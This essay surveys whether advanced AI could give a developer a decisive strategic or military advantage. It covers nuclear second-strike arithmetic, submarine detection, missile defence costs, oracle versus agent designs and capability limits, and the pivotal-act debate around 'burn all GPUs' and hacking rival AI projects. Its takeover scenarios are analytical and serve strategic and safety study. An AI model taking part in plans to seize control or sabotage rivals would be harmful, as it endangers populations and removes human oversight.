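# Whether developers of advanced AI would seek decisive military advantage, and how limits on their systems change that

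## The question and the terms needed to judge it

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep that position. A decisive military advantage is one that rests on force. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. Some writers on AI strategy hold that whoever builds it first could gain a decisive strategic advantage, and that even a well-meaning developer might then choose to use that advantage. A developer is the company, government project or alliance of states that builds and controls the system.

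To distinguish the terms, suppose a developer asks a very capable system to help find submarines. Navies put nuclear missiles aboard submarines so that their country can still retaliate after losing its forces on land, and the threat of retaliation is the main obstacle to dominating a nuclear power. Reliable detection would therefore be very valuable, but how valuable, and to whom, depends on who is asking and what kind of system they use.

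### Where the claim comes from

The phrase "decisive strategic advantage" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), but the idea is older, as the blogger Pimpale explains in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good noted that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing even more intelligent machines, and that repeating this process could leave humans far behind.

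Bostrom asked how such a cycle would affect competition between projects. If the transition from human level to far above it takes days or weeks, the first project to start will almost certainly finish before the next one begins. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time. If it takes somewhere in between, a modest lead can still be enough. In one of his examples, the transition takes a year and the leader is six months ahead. People do most of the work of improving the system for the first nine months, then the system does most of it and progress speeds up sharply. The leader therefore finishes three months before its follower reaches the fast phase.

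Bostrom distinguishes having a decisive military advantage from deciding to use it. His comparison is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, when the United States may have had such an advantage or been able to get one. It could have threatened to bomb any country that started a nuclear programme, a course that Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured. It could also have traded the monopoly for an international authority with sole control of the weapons. The United States offered a version of that trade in 1946, but Stalin refused, and three years later the Soviet Union had its own bomb.

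Although the holder in the nearest precedent did not take the chance, Bostrom thinks a power with superintelligence and a big enough lead would be more likely to, partly because doing so could require far less destruction. A state that could disarm every other state without killing anyone would be more tempted than one that had to burn cities. The result would be a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top, which might be a democracy or a tyranny.

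### How much, and for how long

Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage when it has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, uses a later definition from forthcoming work by Coates. Under this definition, the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers "across all levers of power" and sustain the position "indefinitely".

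Bostrom's wording concerns the position the holder could reach, by any mix of means. A state that could find and sink every missile submarine might therefore qualify through force alone. Under the later wording, it would also have to prevail in trade, finance and diplomacy. It might do that by threatening force, but anyone making that claim would have to show that the threat worked.

The two definitions also differ on duration. Bostrom writes of turning a temporary advantage into a permanent singleton, so the holder still has to make it permanent. Patell and Guest make permanence part of the definition. Suppose a developer can track submarines for two years, until its rivals build quieter ones. It has a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense if two years is long enough to impose a lasting order. In Patell and Guest's sense, it has one only if it can also make its position last. This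 matters in practice because rivals who expect an American lead to fade need reassurance only until it does. Patell and Guest think it is "not at all clear" that an advantage that meets their definition is possible.

The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the holder's situation. A technology that would have been enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The entry also notes that domination may require much more than the power to destroy. Many arguments conflate the two.

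Looser phrases are common. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), predicts "a decisive economic and military advantage". *Counter considerations on AI arms races* treats this as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That seems a fair reading of the ambition, but a large lead in wealth and weapons does not by itself show that every rival would have to give in. RAND found no universally agreed definition even of "strategic advantage", a concept central to British security policy.

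Pimpale narrows the term in another way, counting an actor as having the advantage only if it also has the "plausible political will" to use it. The example is a bioweapon that kills 99 per cent of humanity. A terrorist group might accept that outcome but a democracy would not, so under this definition the weapon gives the democracy no such advantage. This is sensible, but it builds the answer to a disputed question into the definition. Most of the disagreement is about whether a developer that could dominate would choose to, so it is better to keep ability and willingness separate.

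### Routes to an advantage

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "dominance doctrine" for the view that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over all others. It lists the means that supporters of this view have in mind. With some additions, these fall into four routes.

The military route uses new weapons of mass destruction, large drone swarms, submarine hunting, or missile defences good enough to blunt retaliation. The cyber route would disable the systems a rival needs to retaliate, without attacking its submarines. This takes much less material. Pimpale points out that a nuclear weapon needs enriched uranium or plutonium, while a cyberweapon needs only a computer, which opens the cyber route to far more actors.

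On the economic route, automated industry multiplies production until whoever controls it can outproduce everyone else. But the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued, in the discussion under Katja Grace's reading-group post *Superintelligence 7* (2014), that an economically dominant private firm would be more likely to have its assets confiscated by force than to start seizing the world's resources without serious repercussions.

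The political route works through persuasion and bargaining. Patell and Guest mention influence operations, and Bostrom imagines a propaganda campaign so effective that other nations disarm voluntarily. Pimpale even includes an enforceable treaty that creates one international AI project and punishes countries that defect, since the project's joint leadership would then hold the advantage without fighting.

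In practice the routes support each other. A serious effort to find submarines, for example, might use stolen naval data, cheap sensors from automated factories, and allies willing to host listening stations. Separating the routes is still useful, because a restriction that blocks one can leave the others open.

### Three kinds of developer

A company that learned where the submarines are would hold a dangerous secret but have no means of sinking them. Katja Grace similarly argued that even if the United States could have dominated the world with the atomic bomb, any small group inside the project would have found that hard. Pimpale adds that usually only states can make open threats. An AI company's hidden drone swarm is valuable only while the government does not know about it.

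A government project has a navy and a chain of command. Bostrom distinguishes the people who engineer a system from those who control whether and how anyone creates it. Scientists and engineers built the atomic bomb under orders from the military, which answered to the government. Bostrom expects governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that they believe is close to a breakthrough.

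The distinction between company and state can become unclear even without nationalisation. Patell and Guest point to the Pentagon's awards of up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as a sign that the government may simply buy what it needs. Foreign governments may also assume a closeness that does not exist, so rivals may treat a company as a government project whatever its intentions. Chinese military researchers, for example, saw the abilities of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an extension of American state power.

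An alliance pools resources and multiplies the people who have to agree. More members means more listening stations for the submarine search, and more governments that could refuse to act on the result. Trust sets the limits. The United States worked on the bomb with Britain and Canada and hid it from the Soviet Union, which was also its ally at the time. Nor would the Western countries necessarily end up with a single project. Davidson and Hadshar, in *Should there be just one western AGI project*, find the case for centralising development unclear and reject the idea that it is inevitable. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most mental tasks.)

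### From oracles to agents

An oracle answers questions but takes no actions of its own. LessWrong's entry *Oracle AI* distinguishes advisors, question-answerers and predictors, which would be useful to a navy in different ways. Asked about submarines, an advisor would recommend a search plan, a question-answerer would explain what traces a hull leaves in the water, and a predictor would give the odds that a submarine will be in a certain patch of sea tomorrow.

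Tool AI does a bounded job under human direction and pursues no goals of its own. An example is a program that sifts sonar recordings and flags unusual ones. A task-limited system may act by itself, but only within one job, such as an underwater drone that can only patrol a single strait and report contacts. An agent plans and carries out sequences of actions to reach a goal. An agent told to find submarines might order satellite images, write its own detection software, send out drones, and change the plan if the drones find nothing. Bostrom divides agents into "genies", which carry out a command and then wait for the next, and "sovereigns", which have an open-ended mandate, but he thinks the difference is not as deep as it seems.

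Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 15* (2014), suggests that these designs vary in how far the system acts on a set of preferences and how much continuing say people have in what it does. The two are rough substitutes, because either the system's preferences or people must direct it. Human direction is slow, though, and she warns that closely overseen systems may not be able to compete with autonomous ones.

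Some doubt that an oracle is as passive as it sounds. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a system has to search an enormous space of possible answers to find a good one, and has to decide how to think as it searches. In his view, the system is therefore already pursuing goals, even if it can't act on the outside world. Bostrom worries more about the oracle's owner, who he thinks would gain immense power from it.

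### Three kinds of limit

A capability limit is any deliberate restriction on what an AI system can do, which subjects it can handle, or what form its answers may take.

A limit on acting cuts the system off from drones, networks and bank accounts, so people must carry out whatever it proposes. This limit turns an agent into an oracle. It doesn't reduce what the system knows, so the navy still gets its search plan but has to supply the ships.

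A limit on subject matter leaves the system free to act but keeps it away from certain topics, such as naval warfare. The limit is hard to define because topics overlap. Detecting a quiet submarine against ocean noise has much in common with tracking whales, so a developer that blocked everything relevant would also lose useful marine science. Bostrom describes a very strict case, a mathematics oracle that accepts only questions in a formal language. Nobody could ask it about submarines in plain words, although a clever user might translate part of the problem into mathematics.

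A limit on form restricts how a system can answer. Bostrom considers an oracle that replies only yes or no and, where people distrust the system, explanations of twenty words or less. Short answers leave a system less room to manipulate its readers, but they give less protection against an owner who can ask many questions. For example, an owner searching for a submarine can halve the search area with each well-chosen yes-or-no question. Twenty answers would pick out one square in about a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), provided the submarine doesn't move.

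Developers can combine these limits, and to call a system "limited" tells an outsider very little until it is clear which ones apply.

When Bostrom compared the designs in 2014, nobody had built any of them. In late 2026 the leading companies sell their most capable systems as agents, and customers use them that way. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a system completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about as far as METR's tasks can measure reliably. The claim about dominance concerns systems well beyond this, but some experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, as Croxton reported in November (*'I was seriously wrong'*, 2026). A developer that wanted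 an oracle now would have to give up income by deliberately withholding abilities it already knows how to sell.

### The four questions

A judgement about a particular developer and a particular system has to answer four questions.

1. Could the developer get a decisive strategic advantage? Finding the submarines is not enough if it cannot also destroy them, or if the rival has other ways to retaliate. A wrong answer is dangerous in either direction, since Patell and Guest warn that rivals who merely believe in the advantage may attack to prevent it.
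2. Would the developer want it, and want it enough to accept the costs and the risk of failure?
3. Who decides? The engineers who run the search, the executives who employ them and the government that commands the fleet may all want different things.
4. What does a capability limit change? It might take away the means, or only slow them down and leave the decision with the same people as before.

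## Could advanced AI give one side a decisive military advantage?

A decisive advantage would be hardest to gain over a rival that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked (a second-strike capability). A state that could defeat everyone except Russia and China would be very powerful, but it would not be able to impose its will on all its rivals. The relevant developer here is a government or an alliance.

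In an interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, argued that disputes between nuclear powers depend less on who is stronger than on who will run more risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia, which can respond to pressure on its most important interests by raising the risk of nuclear war. If AI leaves Russia able to retaliate after a nuclear attack, that limit remains however rich and well armed the leader in AI becomes.

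### What a disarming strike requires

To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker has to find its weapons, destroy them, cut the links that carry launch orders, and stop whatever the rival still manages to launch.

AI is probably best suited to finding the weapons. The United States already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can review, and machine learning could search them for mobile launchers, the trucks on which Russia and China carry some of their missiles. Submarines are harder to find. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, only low-frequency sound travels far through it, and the search area is tens of millions of square miles. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy thinks the most plausible AI system would combine faint evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite radar, and use underwater drones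 to follow whatever it detects. But most such drones can't operate for long, and covering even part of the ocean would take an enormous number of them.

The rival would also respond, often with cheap measures that don't require AI as good as the attacker's. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. An army can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, or drive the real ones faster.

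A weapon is easier to destroy once the attacker knows exactly where it is. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, notes that submarines and mobile launchers are vulnerable once found, while silos don't move but take an almost direct hit to destroy. The difficulty is hitting all of them at once, because a rival may launch as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles, which leaves the attacker minutes. An attacker that knows only roughly where a launcher is has to bombard the whole area, and AI helps by shrinking that area. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post on the same question, points out that China, with about 600 warheads, could hardly spare them to bombard large stretches of ocean.

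Winter-Levy is least sure about the command links. The American command system has more than 150 parts, and an AI-assisted cyberattack on such a system might disable early warning or delay orders. But some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, and losing contact with headquarters does not necessarily prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may order a nuclear response if an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system meant to retaliate automatically if its leadership was gone. Pimpale is much more worried about deterrence than Winter-Levy, but also thinks outright hacking of warning systems is unlikely and expects confusion and delay instead. Delay would still help an attacker who needed another hour to find the remaining launchers.

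Missile defences would have to stop any missiles that survived a first strike. Land-based missiles fired between the United States and Russia or China travel at about 20 times the speed of sound, arrive in less than 30 minutes, and can release decoys that cost much less than interceptors. AI could help to tell warheads from decoys, but it would need reliable data about the decoys, which rivals have a strong reason to falsify. Winter-Levy cites a possible cost of $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might block North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop nuclear weapons delivered in other ways, such as by Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo.

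Testing and production limit all four tasks. An attacker can't rehearse on the real targets, because a trial intrusion into a rival's nuclear network might look like the start of the attack. It can only practise on models of the targets, which are no better than its intelligence about them. It also has to manufacture and launch the satellites, drones and interceptors that its AI designs. The Trump administration estimates that Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, will take three years to build, which the forum post describes as generous.

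### How good is good enough?

Suppose the rival has 200 nuclear weapons, each on its own launcher. The attacker has the same probability *p* of destroying each weapon, independently of the others. On average, 200 × (1 − *p*) weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*²⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each weapon | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 0.004% |
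| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.95% | 0.1 | 90% |

An attacker that wants a 90 per cent chance of complete success against 200 weapons can therefore have only about a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing against each one. If the rival doubles its arsenal to 400, that falls to about 1 in 4,000. Arsenals may well grow. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) says that the United States, China and Russia are all seeking to upgrade their forces, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

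Missile defence reduces the share of weapons the strike must destroy. If the strike destroys 95 per cent of the weapons and interceptors stop nine in ten of the rest, each of the original 200 has a 0.5 per cent chance of getting through. The chance that none gets through rises from 0.004 per cent without interceptors to about 37 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, the interceptors would have to stop about 99 per cent of the surviving weapons.

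The assumption of independence can be wrong in either direction. Suppose all 200 launchers share one weakness, and the attacker's method has a 95 per cent chance of working against every launcher and a 5 per cent chance of working against none. Ten weapons still survive on average, but the chance that none survives is now 95 per cent. A breakthrough in submarine detection, or a flaw in software that every launcher uses, might have a somewhat similar effect, so the table can make deterrence look safer than it is. The risk of a shared weakness is one reason the United States spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers.

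An attacker's early successes can also make later ones less likely, because the first explosions warn the remaining crews, who may scatter or launch. The average doesn't show how unevenly countries distribute their warheads. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200, so a single missed submarine could do as much damage as the whole arsenal in this example.

The attacker would also find it very hard to know that it had reached 99.95 per cent. To establish that rate with 95 per cent confidence from trials alone, it would need about 6,000 successful trials in a row. Those trials would still not cover any countermeasure the rival had kept secret.

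Whether an attacker needs near-perfect success is partly a political question, so the same technology could be decisive for one country and useless to another. Most academics who study deterrence think that if a tenth of the Russian or Chinese arsenal got through, the devastation would make "winning" meaningless. American policy has long followed a different view, damage limitation, which holds that losing twenty cities is much worse than losing two and that the ability to reduce the damage makes threats more credible. Under damage limitation, a 95 per cent success rate might be very useful in a crisis, even though it would be a failure on the first view. The forum post's author adds in the comments that a government that cares less about its civilians needs a smaller lead before it will strike.

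### The dispute over deterrence

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold because an attacker has to succeed everywhere at once, while its rival only has to create doubt that the attack would work, which it can do without the most advanced technology. They cite a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for the next 20 years and beyond.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that old technology can be an advantage. A nuclear weapon needs no computer to explode, and the American arsenal is not networked, so nobody can hack the weapons directly. A rival that felt threatened could also let more people order a launch, build its own version of Dead Hand, or even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own soil. The detonation might cause a nuclear winter without any missile being launched, so no missile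 shield could prevent it. Goldstein and Salib "remain unsure" whether all this would be enough.

Such measures are dangerous because they make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists accidents and miscalculation by machines among the risks that other studies associate with AI in nuclear forces. Nuclear war could become more likely even if the ability to launch a second strike survived.

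Other sources also support durability, though some of this support is hard to check. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report the political scientist James Fearon's view that even superintelligence would have difficulty overcoming the available countermeasures. Patell and Guest report that Coates, whose definition they borrow, thinks technical conditions make a decisive strategic advantage unlikely even if only one country has powerful AI. In February 2026 they listed Coates's paper only as a forthcoming manuscript, and they give its conclusion but not its argument.

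Pimpale replies that the obstacles have held because overcoming them was too expensive, not because it was physically impossible. The argument rests on the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to neutralise each weapon the other adds. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so nobody tries to win by building interceptors. If AI cuts the interceptor's cost to $100,000 while the rival still pays $1 million per missile, building interceptors becomes worthwhile. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford dense networks of radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

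The evidence for a tenfold cut in costs is weaker than the conclusion requires. Pimpale uses the accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales and administration for another 21 or 22 per cent. If AI reduced both to zero, total costs would fall by about 50 to 70 per cent. For a tenfold cut, production costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 per cent, and Pimpale does not assume better robots. Pimpale argues, however, that parts are overpriced too. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. A tenfold saving is therefore conceivable, but suppliers throughout the chain would have to cut their prices too.

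Geography also changes the interceptor example. Interceptors orbit the earth, so most are in the wrong place when a missile takes off. The forum post says the United States would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18, and many more against a faster missile. At Pimpale's lower price, that is $160 million of interceptors to stop a $1 million missile, and a rival can multiply that cost by firing many missiles together from one area. But if a first strike had already reduced the rival to ten missiles, about 16,000 interceptors might be enough, and a large power could easily afford the $1.6 billion. Cheap interceptors would therefore be useful mainly against an arsenal that had already been damaged.

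*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* similarly argues that an attacker probably couldn't destroy every weapon or silence every command post, but that a partly successful strike and a partly successful shield could plausibly work together. On this view, a nuclear arsenal mainly gives a rival time, and its value depends on what the rival can do with that time. The post concludes that AI would "probably not" give an attacker a decisive advantage over China, which has its own AI industry and could keep improving its second strike. Russia has a large and varied arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI, so it might gradually lose everything except its nuclear weapons. Smaller nuclear powers would be easier to disarm or pressure because they have fewer warheads and depend more on others.

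Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be underestimating it, like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Goldstein and Salib, by contrast, consider it a common mistake to assume that an AI can do anything, however difficult. The gorilla comparison is a good reason to be less confident that deterrence will last, but it doesn't identify a way to defeat a deterrent. A government considering a first strike would need a specific method and reasons to trust it.

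The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could change their conclusion, and Pimpale's argument depends on one side having a large lead. The camps differ mainly on whether a rival would have the time and means to respond.

### How large a lead, and for how long?

According to Winter-Levy, a window of vulnerability opens when AI progress turns into military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. Something like this happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was better at tracking Soviet submarines than most people realised, partly because the submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters. Even then, the Navy could not have carried out a disarming strike.

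AI might open a much larger window of military advantage. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes a scenario in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, so that a decade brings a century's worth of research. The United States is building twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. In this scenario, before the last of them first deployed, submarine detection would already be 50 years ahead of where planners expected it to be when the class retired.

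This is a thought experiment, and Pruet and colleagues say there are very few measurements of how much AI speeds up science. It also concerns scientific knowledge rather than the number of sensors in the water, and the same acceleration could help engineers build quieter submarines. It does show how much a short lead could matter. If AI makes research ten times faster, a country that is one year ahead can do ten years of research while its rival does one.

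Construction would be slower. Suppose the leader starts work on a three-year missile shield as soon as it has the necessary AI. If its rival gets equally good AI a year later, the rival has two years to use that AI on countermeasures before the shield is finished. If the rival gets it four years later, the shield is already in place. Better software for analysing existing intelligence takes much less time to deploy, and Winter-Levy warns that rivals might not notice it. A window of advantage that depends on software could therefore open with a shorter lead and less warning.

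Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that the leader in AI might not gain a decisive advantage if a follower is close behind. Progress may be too continuous for any one level of capability to give its owner power over everyone at the level below, though people who want to win an AI race often imagine such a level. To use illustrative numbers, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

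There are also reasons to expect leads to shrink. If extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, the follower can catch up more easily. It can also train its own model on answers from the leader's model, or steal that model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies' security at about two or three on a five-level scale, where level five means a company could withstand the best-resourced state attackers. A thief would still need the computers and skill to run the model and improve it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also accept that the gap could widen if AI systems keep finding better ways to train their successors and those gains don't run out quickly.

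This argument needs followers to be close behind the leader, but it is hard to establish how close they are today. Pruet and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that only a few countries produce frontier models (the most capable ones), "although many groups are not far behind". That supports Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum where the follower is another company or a country with a strong AI industry. However, this general judgement gives no gap in months, and eight months is a long time in this field. It also doesn't help Russia much if the forum post is right about Russia's position in AI. The close-follower argument is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that the United States could soon dominate China, but a weak reason to think every nuclear state is safe.

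Countries with similar models might also differ greatly in what they can do with them. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers technical problems whose solutions are easy to check, for which an AI system is worth using even if each attempt has only a tiny chance of success. If that chance is one in 1,000, a country that can run 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, while a country with the same model and ten times the computing power is almost certain to succeed. A country that is behind may therefore need comparable computing power, as well as a comparable model, to deny the leader an advantage.

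Armed forces also have to adopt what the laboratories produce. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on assimilation, not on the technology itself. Testing equipment, rewriting doctrine and retraining crews all take time, which shortens the lead. If the leader's military is slow to make these changes, it could lose much of its advantage to a follower that makes them faster.

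### Routes that avoid nuclear war

A country that leads in AI might not need to disarm its rivals if it could outgrow them. The forum post describes a country that uses AI to build overwhelming wealth and conventional forces, then demands one concession at a time, each too small to justify nuclear war. Deniable attacks on the rival's industry would widen the gap. The post cites the Soviet Union as a precedent, since it collapsed partly under the economic pressure of an arms race even though its rivals never defeated it in war.

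Winter-Levy's counterexample is North Korea. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times its economic output but can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes. The Soviet case is also weaker than it looks, because although the state fell, its nuclear arsenal passed to Russia, which still resists American pressure. Economic superiority may help to exhaust a rival over decades, but that is much less than being able to dictate to it. The post acknowledges that the strategy of small demands is risky too, because nobody can reliably predict which demand a frightened or humiliated leader will refuse.

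Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks AI could most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin in cyber operations. But he thinks fighting better in cyberspace falls far short of leaving an enemy defenceless. An attacker cannot reliably get into a system that its owner has disconnected from every network. Russia has had every incentive to use its full range of cyber weapons against Ukraine but has not disabled Ukrainian society. That record comes from human hackers, so it is only modest evidence about a much more capable system.

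The case that persuasive AI could give one side a decisive advantage depends on whether its targets have help. The forum post predicts that highly persuasive AI would work very well on an ordinary person alone, but much less well on a leader whose own AI advisers check the arguments. Weisiger doubts that any message could make soldiers or officials act against their core interests, and adds that people who suspect an AI wrote the propaganda may resist harder. These are predictions about systems that nobody has built, and neither writer has direct evidence for them.

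A country leading in AI could still gain a great deal without threatening any nuclear power's survival. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten America's existence. A country with a large AI lead might win wars of this kind repeatedly. They argue that if that country were China, the United States could lose its ability to police the world but still be able to defend its own territory. This would be a large military advantage for China but not a decisive one, though that would be little comfort to the smaller states caught in these wars.

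Even these gains are uncertain, because most wars are limited. Governments fight them for particular aims, with a fraction of their resources, and stop when the aim no longer justifies the losses. The United States had far better technology than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and failed in both. Opponents also adapt to new technology. Weisiger points out that both sides in Ukraine now counter drones with jamming and simple netting, and that an army has to keep replacing the systems it loses, so its factories limit what its AI can achieve. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) argues that a small specialised model that makes cheap attack drones more accurate can matter more than a far more powerful general one. A country well behind in frontier AI could use such models to inflict heavy losses on a richer opponent.

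This objection applies less to a fight for survival, where a government would use everything it had. AI could also weaken the objection, because a government whose machines did most of the fighting might continue a limited war that voters would otherwise make it abandon. But Weisiger argues that the United States failed to impose its preferred form of government on Iraq and Afghanistan for reasons other than a lack of military capacity, and more capable weapons would not have solved that problem.

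## Why a well-intentioned developer might seek it, and the objections

A developer could seek a decisive strategic advantage without being hungry for power. One argument for doing so is that careless developers will build AI that kills everyone unless a careful developer, which could be a company, stops them first. Another is that somebody will use AI to dominate the world, so it would be better for democracies to do it. The developer in this case is a government or an alliance. Both arguments depend on the advantage being attainable, which is far from certain against a rival with nuclear weapons.

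### The pivotal act argument

A pivotal act is a single action, made possible by advanced AI, that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, made the best-known case for one. It has five steps:

1. AI far more capable than people will kill everyone unless its developers align it, which means getting it to pursue the goals they intend. Alignment is hard, so careless developers will fail at it.
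2. The ability to build such AI will spread. In 2022 Yudkowsky estimated that two years after one developer could destroy the world, five others would be able to.
3. A careful developer that merely keeps its own AI safe does nothing to stop the others.
4. Persuasion and regulation won't stop them in time either.
5. The first careful developer with powerful AI must therefore use it to stop everyone else.

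Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act was to "burn all GPUs", the chips that train and run AI. He chose it to show how much power such an act would take and said he wasn't proposing it. The AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes the passage in his reply, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). In the same passage, Yudkowsky rules out gentler versions because he thinks no act is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop every other project.

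A developer that could destroy every AI chip could overrule any government that wanted to keep its chips, and would have to do so again whenever someone built a new chip factory. That power is close to a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense, even if the developer never used it for anything else.

Soares acknowledges that this would give a few people enormous influence over the future. He thinks they should end the emergency without imposing their own values, then leave the larger decisions to a process in which humanity can take its time. He is hopeful partly because he expects anyone competent enough to align a superintelligence to see the need to give up control. But outsiders couldn't check that prediction about character beforehand, and the developer would decide when the emergency was over. By contrast, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that developers will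 probably find it easier to build AI that follows instructions than AI that acts on good values of its own, and that the people giving the instructions will naturally prefer their own values to everyone else's.

The argument also works only if alignment is hard enough that careless developers would fail, but easy enough that a careful one can succeed before its lead runs out. If alignment is easier than that, nobody has to stop the careless developers. If it is harder, the careful developer will also fail, and its attempt at a pivotal act may kill everyone. Nobody knows how wide that range of difficulty is. Yudkowsky and Soares now put the difficulty at the high end, arguing in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. Kraus (2025), reviewing the book in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three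 Unsettled Questions*, considers that case unproven.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if AI improves fairly gradually, the first AGI won't be able to do anything like build tiny robots that melt the world's chips. It would have to use more conventional methods, such as hacking into rival projects to sabotage them. A developer in that position could attack its rivals well before it could be sure of defeating them.

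### The harm done by the intention

Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction and that the world may need to shut down dangerous projects. In *Pivotal Act Intentions* (2022), he objects to an AI developer planning to shut them down by force, because such a plan causes harm years before anyone carries it out.

Rivals will probably hear of the project, because staff move between companies. They will then fear for their property and even their physical safety, and will hurry to build AGI first. The project also has to recruit people who are willing to break into other companies' systems and violate national borders. An executive who hires such people may wonder whether one of them will leave with a copy of the AI and use it against the company for what they see as a greater good. A team that has spent years preparing for a decisive moment will also feel pressure to act quickly once it has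 the means.

*AGI deployment as an act of aggression* argues that many people would fear an aligned AGI almost as much as an unaligned one, because it would give an immense advantage to whoever set its goals. A government that expected a foreign company to destroy its chips with an AI would have good reason to stop that company, even if the AI was perfectly obedient.

Critch thinks there is an alternative. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. He even supports developing ways to destroy computer hardware in an emergency, provided AI developers are not the ones planning to build them.

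John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, replied under *Pivotal Act Intentions* that demonstrations of danger don't reliably produce bans. His example was gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. People had seen the dangers and had plenty of ideas for regulation, but governments had not banned the research. The United States has since restricted federal funding for some of it, but no worldwide ban exists. Wentworth added that Critch had listed the difficulties of acting alone without showing that this was harder than getting every major government to act together.

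Critch answered that Wentworth had weighed the consequences of the act but not those of intending it. A developer that plans a pivotal act frightens its rivals as soon as they learn of the plan, but it gets the benefit only if it wins the race, keeps control of its AI and carries out the act successfully. If five careful developers all make such plans, they will all have made the race more frantic, even though at most one of them will perform the act.

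This is a good reason to reject the plan if any other route has a reasonable chance of working. It is less persuasive to someone who agrees with Wentworth that the alternatives have almost none. Both men are partly predicting what governments will do. The example of gain-of-function research supports Wentworth's pessimism but doesn't settle the question, since governments have reached binding agreements on other dangerous technologies.

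Critch later described a possible shared solution, in which several states and companies would each build part of an "AI immune system". This system would combine a more secure internet with devices that could disable computers running rogue AI by emitting an electromagnetic pulse. He called this a pivotal process because no single institution would carry it out.

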